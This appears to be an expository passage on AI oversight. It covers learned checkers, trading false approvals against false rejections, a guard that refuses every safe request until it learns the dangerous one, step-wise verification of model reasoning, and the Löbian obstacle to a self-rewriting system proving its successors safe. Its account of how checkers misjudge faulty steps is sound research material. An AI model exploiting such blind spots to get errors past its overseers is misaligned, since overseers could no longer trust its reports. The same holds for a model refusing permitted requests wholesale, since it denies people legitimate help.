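Many overseers are *learned checkers*, models trained on examples of good and bad work. *Verify to Amplify* showed that forbidding a checker from ever approving bad work can raise the number of mistakes it makes while learning from the order of log |H| to |H| − 1, where H is the set of candidate checkers. Specifying one member of H takes log₂|H| bits, so the number of mistakes can grow exponentially with the length of the checker's description rather than in proportion to it.

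Suppose exactly one of 1,048,576 possible requests is dangerous, and a guard has to learn which one. After each decision, an expert tells the guard whether the request was safe. A guard that must never allow the dangerous request has to refuse every new request until it has identified the dangerous one, so it could wrongly refuse all 1,048,575 safe requests. A guard that is permitted one false approval can allow every request until the expert reports that one was dangerous, and then refuse only that request.

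This is an extreme case, but *Verify to Amplify* finds more generally that permitting one more false approval can eliminate arbitrarily many false rejections. Whether an overseer can tolerate another false approval depends on the harm it would do. If approving a request would give away the instructions for a weapon, even one false approval is too many. Some of the same researchers showed earlier that a checker learning from a fixed random sample can need a number of examples proportional to |H| if it must be perfectly sound.

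False rejections matter less when the model can try again. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step argument right 10 per cent of the time. It will get the whole argument right only once in 10^20 attempts. If a perfect checker accepts or rejects each step before the model moves on, the model needs about ten attempts per step, or 200 in total. A checker that wrongly rejects some correct steps increases the number of attempts, but one that wrongly approves steps lets errors into the argument.

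The result requires that the checker can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. How the checker learns also matters. If it learns only from records of an expert checking a model's work, its later mistakes may lead the model to produce kinds of faulty steps that rarely appear in those records. The rate of false approvals can then be much higher than if the expert had corrected the checker's own decisions.

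### Proving that a successor is safe

The fixed proof checker doesn't need a tower of supervisors because it never rewrites itself. A system that does rewrite itself might be designed to prove that its successor will be safe. Suppose it acts only when it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe, and its successor would follow the same rule. The successor would then do only what T proves safe, but the obvious proof that it will be safe also requires showing that whatever T proves safe really is safe, which T can't prove in general.

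In 1955, Martin Löb published a theorem about any theory T that includes arithmetic. T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that T already proves.

This follows from Gödel's theorem that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", and add "φ is false" as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T doesn't prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction only if T proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

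Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. A system can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory if T can prove that the weaker theory is reliable. But that successor's own successor must then use an even weaker theory. Suppose the first theory has 100 extra axioms, each stating that the theory without it is reliable. If each generation drops one, the axioms run out after 100 generations.

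A system can sometimes verify its successors without trusting T's proofs in general. If every successor begins with an instruction to refuse requests that start with 111, T can prove that all of them obey the rule, whatever the rest of their code does. The system needs the general argument only when it leaves the successor free to find its own safe actions.

The obstacle also depends on the successor's proofs having no length limit. If they are limited to a million symbols, T can prove that the successor will never be misled about a particular statement φ. Either φ has a proof that short, and T proves φ too, or it has none, and T can confirm this by checking every string of up to a million symbols. Checking them all is infeasible in practice, so a system would need a shorter argument.

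Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's obstacle applies to systems that require proof before acting. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed in 2016 that a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements can come to trust its own future probabilities in a certain sense. Their algorithm is far too slow to use, and this kind of trust doesn't guarantee the system's actions will be safe.

People face a version of the same problem when they rely on a proof checker, but they don't need the checker's theory to prove its own reliability. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement. In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light to verify a model of HOL Light's own core. To cover the full system, he had to add an axiom that HOL Light doesn't normally include, so anyone who relies on that result needs some other reason to believe the axiom.
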